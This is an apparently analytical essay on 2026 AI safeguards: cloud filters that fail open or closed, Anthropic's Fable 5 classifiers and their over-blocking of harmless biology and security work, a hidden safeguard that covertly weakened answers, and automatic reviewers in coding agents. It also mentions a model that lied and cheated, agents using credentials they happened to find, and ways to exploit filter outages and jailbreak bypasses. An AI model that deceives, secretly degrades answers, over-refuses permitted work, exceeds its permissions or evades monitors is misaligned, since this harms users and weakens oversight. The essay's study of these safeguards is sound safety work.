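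OpenAI probably lost little by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, noted that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. It already had a new flagship to sell. But OpenAI would also have lost little by waiting in April 2025, when GG was in service and HH was only a routine update, so this cannot fully explain why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

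OpenAI kept developing stronger models. According to Zeff, it turned to improving the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage of a model's life: isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

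## Cloud content filters: what happens when the filter is slow or down

Companies that offer AI models through the cloud have to decide in advance what happens to a request when a safety filter breaks or takes too long. Some have published their rules. Microsoft and Google let the request through unchecked, but Anthropic and OpenAI, in their coding agents, block an action if the safety check doesn't return a verdict.

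Because the pressures here are uptime and latency, these rules come closer than the earlier cases to trading safety directly for reliability, though none of the companies describes the choice as spending an error budget.

### Microsoft's rule

Azure OpenAI runs prompts and replies through classifiers that grade the text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, from safe to high severity. When the filter blocks a prompt, the developer gets an HTTP 400 error. When it cuts off a reply, the code is 200 and a field lists "content_filter" as the reason the reply ended.

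According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request "still completes without content filtering". The developer gets a 200 code and a normal-looking reply, plus an error object with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for this object. An October 2024 version of the guidance, *Content filtering*, already contained the same rule.

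Microsoft thus leaves the developer to decide whether to show unfiltered text. With a few lines of code, an application that waits for the whole reply can check for the error object and withhold the text, so that the system fails closed. But if the developer doesn't know about the object, the application will show users the unfiltered reply.

Anyone with direct access to the service, including a customer who wants to misuse the model, can also see from the object that the filter is off. Microsoft separately monitors for abuse, so that customer might still lose access later.

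Failing open also protects Microsoft's uptime figures, because unfiltered replies count as successes. Microsoft gives no reason for the rule, so this may be a side effect and not the motive.

### Checking text after the user has seen it

Chatbots usually stream their replies, showing text while the model is still generating it. By default, Azure OpenAI holds this text in a buffer until the filter has checked it, then releases it in chunks. With Microsoft's asynchronous filter, the text goes out immediately and the check runs in the background.

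Suppose a model writes 300 characters a second, the buffer holds 600, and each check takes 0.3 seconds. The user waits 2.3 seconds for the first words. Without the buffer, they appear almost at once. A reply of 3,000 characters takes about ten seconds to finish either way, provided the model keeps writing during the checks. The asynchronous filter therefore mainly shortens the wait at the start, which many latency targets measure. Under a target like Bloomberg's, which requires 99.9% of replies to begin within half a second, every long reply in this example would start too late if it were buffered.

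Users may see harmful text before the filter stops it. In *Content streaming*, Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the violation, or roughly 170 English words. In Microsoft's sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the opening words arrive before the filter detects protected text and ends the reply. The application can delete the words, but the user may already have read or copied them. The delay hardly matters for song lyrics, but a short set of dangerous instructions can fit in 170 words.

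Microsoft recommends the default filter for uses such as public chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous filter for internal development tools or creative writing. It has also made the asynchronous filter easier to get. Zarfati (2023), in *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*, said a preview was coming soon. In October 2024 the filter was still in preview, open only to customers Microsoft had approved for modified filtering. It is now a standard feature for all customers.

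Some developers treat the buffer as a fault. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a programming toolkit, describes text that arrives slowly and "in big chunks" as an Azure issue. It lists the asynchronous filter among user-reported solutions and also suggests a function that smooths the stream. Smoothing is the safer remedy for jerky text because the filter still checks everything first, but it can't make the first words arrive sooner.

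Amazon offers the same choice in Bedrock Guardrails, its filters for models on Bedrock. By default, the filters scan each chunk before the user sees it, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, but a developer can switch to asynchronous checking with one setting. AWS then blocks later text once it finds a problem, but doesn't promise a limit on how much the user can see first. Asynchronous mode also can't mask sensitive information such as a phone number, since the number may already be on the screen.

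### Google's rule and the gateways

Google's equivalent is Model Armor, which screens prompts and replies for Gemini models. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the platform skips the check and continues if Model Armor is temporarily unreachable, has an internal error, or is not offered in the region handling the request. Google warns that this can expose unscreened text, and says it built the integration "for high availability during connection failures". None of the other cloud documentation links uptime to a weaker safeguard this explicitly.

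Google treats a customer's mistakes differently from outages. If Model Armor is set to block, the platform still reports errors in permissions or quotas, and a request that names a missing configuration template fails. A good argument for this distinction is that a setup mistake could leave the filter off for months, while an outage usually ends within hours. But Google also lets requests through in regions without Model Armor, where they could go unscreened for months.

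When a customer attaches a Model Armor template to a request, Google ignores the platform's built-in safety filters. If Model Armor then fails and its check is skipped, the only protection left may be the model's own training. Customers who instead use Google's project-wide "floor settings" can run both sets of filters together.

The gap is also harder to notice than Microsoft's. Promptfoo, a company that makes AI testing tools, warns in its guide *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* that a successful reply does not prove that screening ran. It advises customers to turn on logging and count skipped checks separately from clean results.

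AWS's streaming guide does not cover what happens if the guardrail fails. But customers can run cloud filters through a gateway, a program that sits between their application and the model, and some gateways block requests by default when the filter fails. The sample configuration in API7's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* waits two seconds for Amazon's result and blocks the request if none arrives. Prompts and replies have separate settings, so a customer could let unchecked prompts through but still block unchecked replies. In LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor*, a request also fails by default when Google's filter has an error.

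The same filter can therefore fail open in the cloud provider's product and closed in a gateway. This is probably because customers buy gateways partly to control traffic, while a cloud provider must keep its models available to everyone.

Even a gateway that fails closed may have gaps. If API7's software can't match Amazon's masked text to the right parts of a conversation, it forwards the original, unmasked text. MuleSoft, another gateway maker, has a policy for Amazon's guardrails that does not moderate streamed replies. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* recommends switching off Google's floor settings when they conflict with Kong's plugin, because the floor settings fail in some modes, including streaming. The plugin still checks what passes through Kong, but traffic that takes another route would lose the protection of the floor settings.

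### Coding agents block the action

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that use a model to edit files and run commands for a user. Each has a mode that sends certain actions to a second model for approval instead of asking the user. If the second model gives no usable answer, the action does not run.

In Claude Code, a dim line under the action tells the user that the check "had no usable answer". Anthropic lists several ways this can happen, with different consequences:

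| Problem with the check | What happens |
|---|---|
| The classifier is overloaded, unreachable or too slow | Claude Code denies the action, and Claude usually retries within seconds |
| The classifier's answer is unreadable | Claude Code denies the action, and a retry usually works |
| A separate safety filter refuses the classifier's request because of something earlier in the conversation | Claude Code denies the action and tells Claude to move on to other tasks |
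| The conversation is too long for the classifier, and Claude Code can't shorten it | A user who is present gets a permission prompt; in an unattended run, the action generally does not go ahead |

During an outage, Claude can still do tasks that only read files. When Anthropic's servers perform the check, the turn stops after ten responses in a row without a verdict, and an unattended run ends with an error. The user can try again, approve actions personally, or have Claude Code send its own requests to a classifier instead.

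OpenAI states its rule most clearly in the Codex source code. *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, a developers' note on an early version of the reviewer, says the reviewer fails closed on "timeout, startup failure, malformed output, or any other review error". OpenAI's *Auto-review* adds that Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone does not prove an action unsafe.

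An agent that mistakes a failed check for a genuine block may abandon useful work because it believes a reviewer has judged its plan dangerous. When a separate safety filter refused the classifier's request, older versions of Claude Code gave Claude the same message as for a genuine block.

Failing closed protects only the actions that reach the check. By default, Claude Code applies a user's narrow allow rules, such as one for "npm test", before its classifier runs, so those commands can still run during an outage. Anthropic offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, and says it "trades latency for coverage". With that setting on, an outage would also block more of the user's work.

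### Outages and sudden blocks

No known public incident report from Microsoft, Google or AWS gives the number of requests that went unchecked during a filter outage. That does not show such outages are rare, because a filter that fails open is easy to miss.

Failures that block work are easier to find. Vaughan's *Guardian Review IDs, Timeouts and Delta Transcripts* reports that in March 2026 an error in Microsoft's Azure service left some Codex reviews without a verdict, and Codex denied the actions under review. OpenAI's developers traced the problem to leftover pieces of the model's reasoning in the data and fixed that without making the reviewer more permissive.

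Claude Code had a similar fault. When a user's login token expired, or another session replaced it, every request to the classifier failed, and Claude Code denied every action that needed checking until the token was renewed. Anthropic changed the program to renew the token and retry once. In both cases the developers repaired the check and kept the rule that a missing verdict blocks the action.

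Azure customers have also used Microsoft Q&A, the company's public help forum, to report sudden blocks. In April 2026, some found that their requests were being rejected because of an invalid filter policy. They got around the problem by creating new filters. A forum moderator from Microsoft's external staff shared the workaround to help others "reduce down time" and asked for details to investigate the cause.

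The same month, Xinyu He, a Microsoft employee, reported that a deployment of GPT-5.4 had begun to refuse everything, even "hi", although nobody had changed the code. He asked whether the content filter could be disabled for everyone. Azure's filter normally returns an error code or a marker, but these refusals read "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request", so the fault may have been in the model. If so, disabling the filter would have removed protection without fixing the problem.

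In another thread about refusals, someone on Microsoft Q&A suggested trying an older model, testing a filter at its lowest threshold to isolate the fault, and applying for modified filtering. Lowering the threshold is a sensible test, but a customer whose application starts working again has little reason to raise it afterwards.

A filter can also become more permissive without warning. One customer reported on Microsoft Q&A that the filter now allowed inputs it had once blocked, and could not tell whether the filter had become more accurate or less sensitive. The customer asked for a history of configuration changes, which would at least have shown whether someone had altered the settings.

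### When each design is defensible

Failing open is easiest to defend when the users are known, the text is unlikely to cause serious harm, and stopping the service would hurt people. In November 2025, Müller asked Microsoft for help because its self-harm filter was blocking transcripts of therapy sessions. The users were licensed clinicians, and the patients had consented. That filter was working, but a broken one that failed closed could cause similar disruption. An unfiltered transcript mostly repeats what the clinician has already heard, so a hospital could reasonably let it through. If the hospital keeps the recording, it could also wait until the filter works again.

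A crisis help line is a harder case because someone who gets an error message may not try again, but an unchecked model could discourage that person from seeking help or describe a method of suicide. Instead of returning an error or running the model unchecked, the operator should have a simpler service ready, such as a fixed message with a phone number and a transfer to a human counselor.

For a public chatbot that could help someone build a weapon, failing closed is the better choice. As the invented chatbot example showed, an outage lets through few harmful requests if they arrive at random, but an attacker can wait for an outage. Azure's error object would make one easy to detect for a customer with direct access. The case for failing closed is weaker if the model reliably refuses such requests without the filter, though an attacker who can already get around the model's training would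 need only the outage.

The case for failing closed is strong for coding agents, because a command that deletes a database takes effect immediately and may be impossible to undo. Failing closed usually takes up a few minutes of a developer's time, and a developer who is present can approve the action. An unattended overnight job may lose hours, but someone can normally run it again.

Microsoft and Google serve all these kinds of customer, so no single rule will suit everyone. They could offer a setting that blocks unchecked text, as API7 and LiteLLM already do. A hospital could then keep its transcripts running during an outage while a public chatbot blocked unchecked text, and neither customer would have to write its own code to detect the outage.

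## Claude Fable 5, 2026: filters set wide and then narrowed

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters that it knew would block many harmless requests. Building more precise filters would have delayed the release of its most capable public model. Over the next three months, Anthropic changed the filters four times. It made a hidden one visible, tightened another after the US government intervened, and twice loosened them to reduce false positives.

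The cloud filters in the previous cases had broken or timed out, but Claude Fable 5's filters were working as Anthropic intended. The documented pressures were false blocks, complaints, government action and the wish to release quickly. Anthropic did not give uptime or latency as a reason for any of the changes.

### A wide safety margin

Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with more safeguards. In April, Anthropic had judged an earlier model of this class too good at hacking to release publicly, and gave it only to selected defenders of critical software through Project Glasswing. In June, those partners received Mythos 5 and everyone else got Fable 5. Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. A fourth safeguard covers the development of frontier AI.

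Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this the safety margin and says it was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

Suppose a classifier usually scores dangerous requests above 60 out of 100. Lowering the blocking threshold from 60 to 30 also stops dangerous requests that the classifier has underestimated and scored between 30 and 60, but it blocks every harmless request in that range too. The lower threshold also makes the filter harder to trick, because a disguise that lowers a dangerous request's score from 70 to 50 would get past a threshold of 60 but not one of 30.

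The filters' safety margin covered almost all of biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that beneficial and dangerous work can look alike. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

Anthropic also had new evidence that the model could make up for missing expertise. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 reports an exercise in which biologists, each paired with an AI expert, used the model to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a plant disease specialist did better than all three teams with one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models.

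Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by "weeks or months", according to Anthropic. The company also had commercial reasons to hurry. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) noted that Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch. Uber had restricted its emergency braking for fear of false alarms, whereas Anthropic, in its hurry, accepted more false alarms from its filters, which hindered people with legitimate questions about biology or security.

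### What the filters blocked

When a classifier triggered in Anthropic's own apps, the request went to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user saw a notice. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal with a reason, unless they had set up a fallback. At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

A fallback still returns an answer, so an ordinary success rate would not show that the answer was weaker. The average also hides the effect on biologists, who would see a fallback after almost every question. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback the day after launch, though Fable 5 soon answered it normally. Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the previous month,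 praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", according to Goldman.

Anthropic later published the cybersecurity rules that its classifiers are meant to apply. The rules define an exploit as code that takes advantage of a flaw in software.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filter should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
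| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, responding to an attack | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

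Like the newer Constitutional Classifiers, the filter works in two stages. The first is a probe that monitors the model's internal activity in every conversation.

At launch, Anthropic published some evidence about harm that its filters missed in this area. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. According to the Anthropic system card, the filter flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but it took an average of 27 turns, so the model had often done some of the work before the attempt was flagged. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of an external bug bounty, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short initial test.

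### The hidden safeguard

Users could not see the safeguard against frontier AI development, which targeted requests such as designing the infrastructure used to train large models. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* quotes the system card's original statement that Fable 5 would answer these requests less well, without telling the user, instead of switching to another model.

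*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the rest of the passage, in which Anthropic described plans to alter the prompt, steer the model's internal activity or use a lightly retrained version. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

Anthropic said it was concerned that Claude could speed up other developers who were building equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Understanding AI suspected that its main worry was rivals, especially in China. The two concerns overlap, because a competitor that copied Claude's abilities without its safeguards would be both a commercial threat and a safety problem.

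Anthropic had a technical reason for hiding the safeguard. When people can see a block, they can reword the request until it gets through, so a visible filter needs a wide margin. A hidden filter can target a narrower set of requests, because someone who receives a poor answer doesn't know whether a safeguard has triggered or which rewording would avoid it. Anthropic said this had let it "ship quickly with very few false positives", in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026).

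That may well be true, but the secrecy also made the claim hard to check, because researchers whom the filter had wrongly flagged would not have known to complain. Each mistake could also do more damage than a visible block. A scientist who gets a refusal can look for help elsewhere, but one who gets a deliberately weakened answer may trust it, or publish a test of the model that understates its abilities.

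Objections came within hours. Nathan Lambert, who develops open AI models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said it strengthened the argument that AI safety was a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

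Late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as flagged requests about biology and security already did. The company apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said users should be able to see which safeguards were in place and why. Its spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

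After the complaints, Anthropic kept restricting the same kind of work, and probably had to block more harmless requests to do so openly. The complaints therefore did not weaken the safeguard in the usual sense.

### The export controls of June 2026

On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to deny access to foreign nationals, even those inside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

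The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the bypass. It found that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic said the bypass reached only the safety margin, where the filter blocks routine defensive work as a precaution. This is a good argument about the vulnerabilities in the report, but weaker evidence about what the same bypass might have produced against harder targets, although Anthropic said the bypass exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models.

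Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for some US organizations after the government approved the move on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said the few answers that got through might contain information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase. It said it had accepted more false positives to block something that was not very dangerous. The benefit was partly political, since the company had worked on the classifier with the government while the controls were in force.

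The suspension lasted about 19 days, more than 600 times the 30-day error budget of a service with a 99.9% target. A company that loosens a filter to improve availability should account for this risk, because a model can also be taken offline when its safeguards seem too weak. Ordinary reliability figures may not record such a loss. The 90-day uptime figure that Anthropic reported in late August covers the whole suspension but is still above 99%, so the absence of its two newest models evidently did not count as downtime.

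### The biology filter in August

Anthropic narrowed the biology filter on 7 August. It first rewrote the classifier's constitution, the list of rules that separates permitted from blocked content, describing harmless uses in more detail. After asking experts inside and outside the company to comment, it produced new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier.

In Anthropic's testing, the update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and study biology, and give health professionals more support with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

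Users had waited 59 days for this change, including the 19 when Fable 5 was unavailable. Anthropic had launched early to avoid a delay of roughly that length. Biology users gained little from the early release, but people working on other subjects got about 40 days of use that they might otherwise have missed.

### A better classifier or a moved boundary?

A company can reduce fallbacks by improving its classifier or by raising its threshold, which usually lets through more dangerous requests. The size of the reduction doesn't show which it did. Suppose the biology filter originally caused 1,000 fallbacks a day, 100 of them for requests it was right to block. An 85% reduction leaves 150. If those include all 100 dangerous requests, the classifier has become much better, but if they include only 70, then 30 dangerous requests a day now reach the stronger model.

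Anthropic's description suggests it did some of each. Rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier should improve its accuracy, and Anthropic says the new version is better at detecting subtle differences between harmless and dual-use questions. But the company's diagram also shows the boundary moving through the safety margin toward dual-use requests.

Anthropic did not publish how often either version of the classifier missed harmful content. It said only that it had verified the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content. That wording allows for exceptions, and readers cannot tell whether these had become more common.

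Anthropic also described the 85% reduction in two ways. In August, it said the reduction applied to all biology-related fallbacks. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said that the safeguards triggered 85% less often for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If the August wording is right and the filter still caught every dangerous request, at least 85% of the original fallbacks must have been for harmless requests. If the September wording is right, total biology fallbacks may have fallen by less than 85%, because researchers' requests still triggered the filter.

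Better classification probably accounts for much of the reduction. Questions about symptoms and lab results have little to do with weapons research, so a classifier with more detailed rules should be able to recognize them. But narrower filters still leave less margin for error with disguised requests. Presenting a dangerous question as homework was pointless when Fable 5 refused nearly all biology, but now that the model answers homework questions, the classifier has to detect the disguise.

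Anthropic could settle most of this by running the old and new classifiers on the same dangerous prompts, including disguised ones, and publishing both miss rates. The test would have to be large, because even if a classifier missed none of 1,000 prompts, we could be 95% confident only that its true miss rate on similar prompts was below about 0.3%.

### New rules for finding vulnerabilities

On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with looser cybersecurity filters. Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Anthropic said this was partly because it had changed its rules to let people use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

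If the old filter blocked such a search because the rules required it, allowing the search removes an intervention but does not correct a mistake. Yet Anthropic also described the improvement as 60% fewer false positives. This is partly fair, because the earlier rules had classed some vulnerability searches as low-risk, and many blocks in that category were only a safety margin. Anthropic did not say how much of the 60% came from the new rules and how much from better classification.

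There was a good case for the new rule. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, whereas attackers often have only the compiled program, and Fable 5.1 still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. Blocking Fable 5.1 from finding flaws would also have denied attackers little, because Opus 5 was already generally available, allowed such searches and found flaws about as often. In tests on open-source software reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model without its safeguards found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, compared with 79.4% for Opus 5. Blocking Fable 5.1 from writing exploits still mattered, because it reached the most serious level of exploit on 17 targets, compared with four for Opus 5.

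The boundary also moved quickly. In June, the government restricted Fable 5 after researchers got it to identify vulnerabilities and demonstrate an exploit. Less than three months later, anyone could use its successor to look for vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits for them.

Anthropic published much more about missed harm for this change than for the biology one:

- The new filter flagged essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's test set.
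- It blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5's filter, in a sample drawn from real traffic.
- An automated attacker, which could try up to 400 times per task and start again after a block, had about as much difficulty with Fable 5.1 as with Fable 5.
- Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, spent about 74 hours attacking the safeguards without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

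Together, these results are good evidence of a better classifier. The old rules already permitted defensive coding, so blocking less of it corrects mistakes, and the tests showed no obvious loss of protection. They could still miss a small loss, because a test in which a filter catches nearly everything is too easy to show whether a newer version is slightly worse on harder cases.

Trajectory Labs also reported 11 possible ways around the safeguards. Anthropic reviewed them and found that one involved only work that its rules allow. In the other ten, the testers had obtained parts of a task through requests that were individually permitted. A more accurate classifier might not prevent this if it judged each request separately by the same rules.

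Anthropic still kept a wide margin because Fable 5.1 was more capable than its predecessor. It said the new filters would continue to block some harmless work and remained more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

### Verified access

Professional biologists and security testers need some of the abilities that Fable's filters are designed to block, so more accurate filters would still block some of their work. Anthropic instead verifies who they are and gives them a model with fewer restrictions.

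Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program accepts organizations that do defensive security work. Its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government, is for professional biology research and drug development. Safeguards outside a member's field still apply, so a verified biologist gets more freedom in biology but not in hacking.

These programs grew slowly. At launch in June, only Glasswing partners could use Mythos 5, and Anthropic promised to give some biomedical researchers access within weeks. By September, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in the life sciences program, but Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations.

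Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and again restricted Fable more than Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams and life scientists can now apply to use Mythos. On one test of scientific work, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. The two are the same model, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. The filters therefore reduced Fable 5.2's performance only slightly on that test, though they may reduce it far more in fields such as virology.

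Verified access relieves the pressure to loosen the filter for everyone, because the people with the strongest complaints can get an exemption. It also creates a new risk that someone who wants to misuse the model could steal an exempt customer's account or join an exempt organization, as in the invented chatbot example. Anthropic therefore keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. It is also introducing a system that lets business customers store this data themselves while automated monitoring continues.

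A wide filter then hinders people with legitimate work who cannot easily get verified. A student, an independent security researcher or a scientist in a country the program does not yet cover may need the same help as a verified laboratory. Complaints from these people would help measure whether a program is too narrow, but such users have less commercial influence than large customers.

OpenAI introduced a similar arrangement in February 2026, before Fable 5 existed. It reroutes requests in Codex to a less capable model when its systems flag them as cybersecurity risks. Security professionals can apply to its Trusted Access program to avoid this. The system also reportedly had a fault that made it flag too many requests. To a programmer, such a fault looks much the same as a deliberately wide margin, since both send ordinary work to a weaker model. But the company can repair a fault without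 giving up any intended protection, whereas narrowing a margin may let more of the dangerous requests through.

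## Coding agents, 2026: automatic review in place of human approval

Claude Code and Codex used to ask the user before most risky actions. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave much of the job of approving these actions to a second AI model, mainly because the questions kept interrupting people. The best evidence suggests that the automatic reviewers stop more dangerous actions than the average user did.

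Neither company gave uptime as a reason. The documented pressures were interruptions, lost working time and users who switched the questions off.

### Approval fatigue

A coding agent can delete files, publish private code or change a production server, so Claude Code originally asked by default before every file edit and shell command, as Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains. Codex needed approval less often because it runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands. It had to ask only before going beyond those limits, even for routine steps such as fetching a web page.

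An agent that stops for approval every few minutes can't finish a job overnight, and people who answer dozens of similar prompts a day tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses the prompts, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Some had written rules that allowed every Python command, which lets an agent run almost any code it writes.

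OpenAI found the same habits among its own staff. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reported that a sizable minority of staff had allowed every command beginning with "python". One person's settings permanently allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the protections off.

The 97% figure doesn't prove that users had stopped paying attention, because most prompts concern harmless commands. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it gets. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude proposed before starting work, so they evidently considered some questions carefully. Testing whether people notice a dangerous command requires showing them one, which Anthropic later did.

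### How Claude Code's auto mode judges an action

Auto mode sends only some actions to its classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the order:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do commands covered by a user's narrow rules, but auto mode suspends rules broad enough to allow any code to run.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can inspect and undo them later.
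3. Shell commands, web requests, edits elsewhere and most other actions go to the classifier. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the quick check flags an action, the classifier considers the same information again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

The classifier has to decide whether the user authorized the particular action, not just whether it serves the user's goal. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" does not authorize Claude to delete a batch of them. More than twenty default rules describe what to block, including sending internal data outside the company, switching off logging and deploying to production.

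Anthropic shows the classifier the user's messages and Claude's commands, but not Claude's explanations or the results of its commands. Otherwise Claude's explanations or instructions hidden in a web page (prompt injection) might lead the classifier to a bad decision. The drawback is that the classifier lacks context. For example, if Claude tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether Claude looked up the job's number or invented it. Claude still reads web pages and files, so a separate probe scans them for hidden instructions and adds a warning.

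After a denial, Claude gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without working around the block, so a false positive usually leads to one retry. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, and an unattended run ends. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, so a user who wants one of these has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

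### How OpenAI's Auto-review differs

In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, called "Guardian" in the Codex source code. It replaces only the person who approves Codex's requests to go beyond the sandbox, and leaves the sandbox itself in place. For each request, a separate reviewer agent reads a shortened transcript, weighs the user's intentions against the likely harm, and returns a decision with a reason.

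According to OpenAI, the reviewer receives command results and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's private reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, as long as it changes nothing. This gives it more context than Anthropic's classifier, but also exposes it to text that an attacker may have written.

If the reviewer denies a request, Codex must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the turn. A user can approve one retry of the exact action that was denied. The reviewer takes that approval into account but can still refuse if company policy forbids the action. A timeout also blocks the action, unlike a timeout in Microsoft's cloud filter.

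### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whatever the tester chose. Anthropic compared the testers' answers with auto mode's decisions on the same commands. It published the totals and the number of disagreements, from which the rest of this table follows:

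| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. Adding the testers as a second check would have stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Uber's operator in Tempe had similarly stopped watching a machine that rarely needed correcting.

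The testers in the study were not working on their own code, so a wrong approval had no consequences for them, and some may have wanted to finish quickly. They also knew that they were being evaluated, though not on what, which could have made them more careful. Anthropic did not report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in the study, and a reviewer that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

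These weaknesses probably don't explain the gap. If developers working on their own code caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch only 41%. The study is good evidence that auto mode does better than the typical user on obvious dangers, but it provides little evidence about careful experts or subtler mistakes.

### What the classifier misses

Anthropic's earlier engineering report describes a harder test, which used 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, for example by using a credential it happened to find. Anthropic also ran tests on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company and 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees.

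| | Quick check alone | Quick check followed by reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

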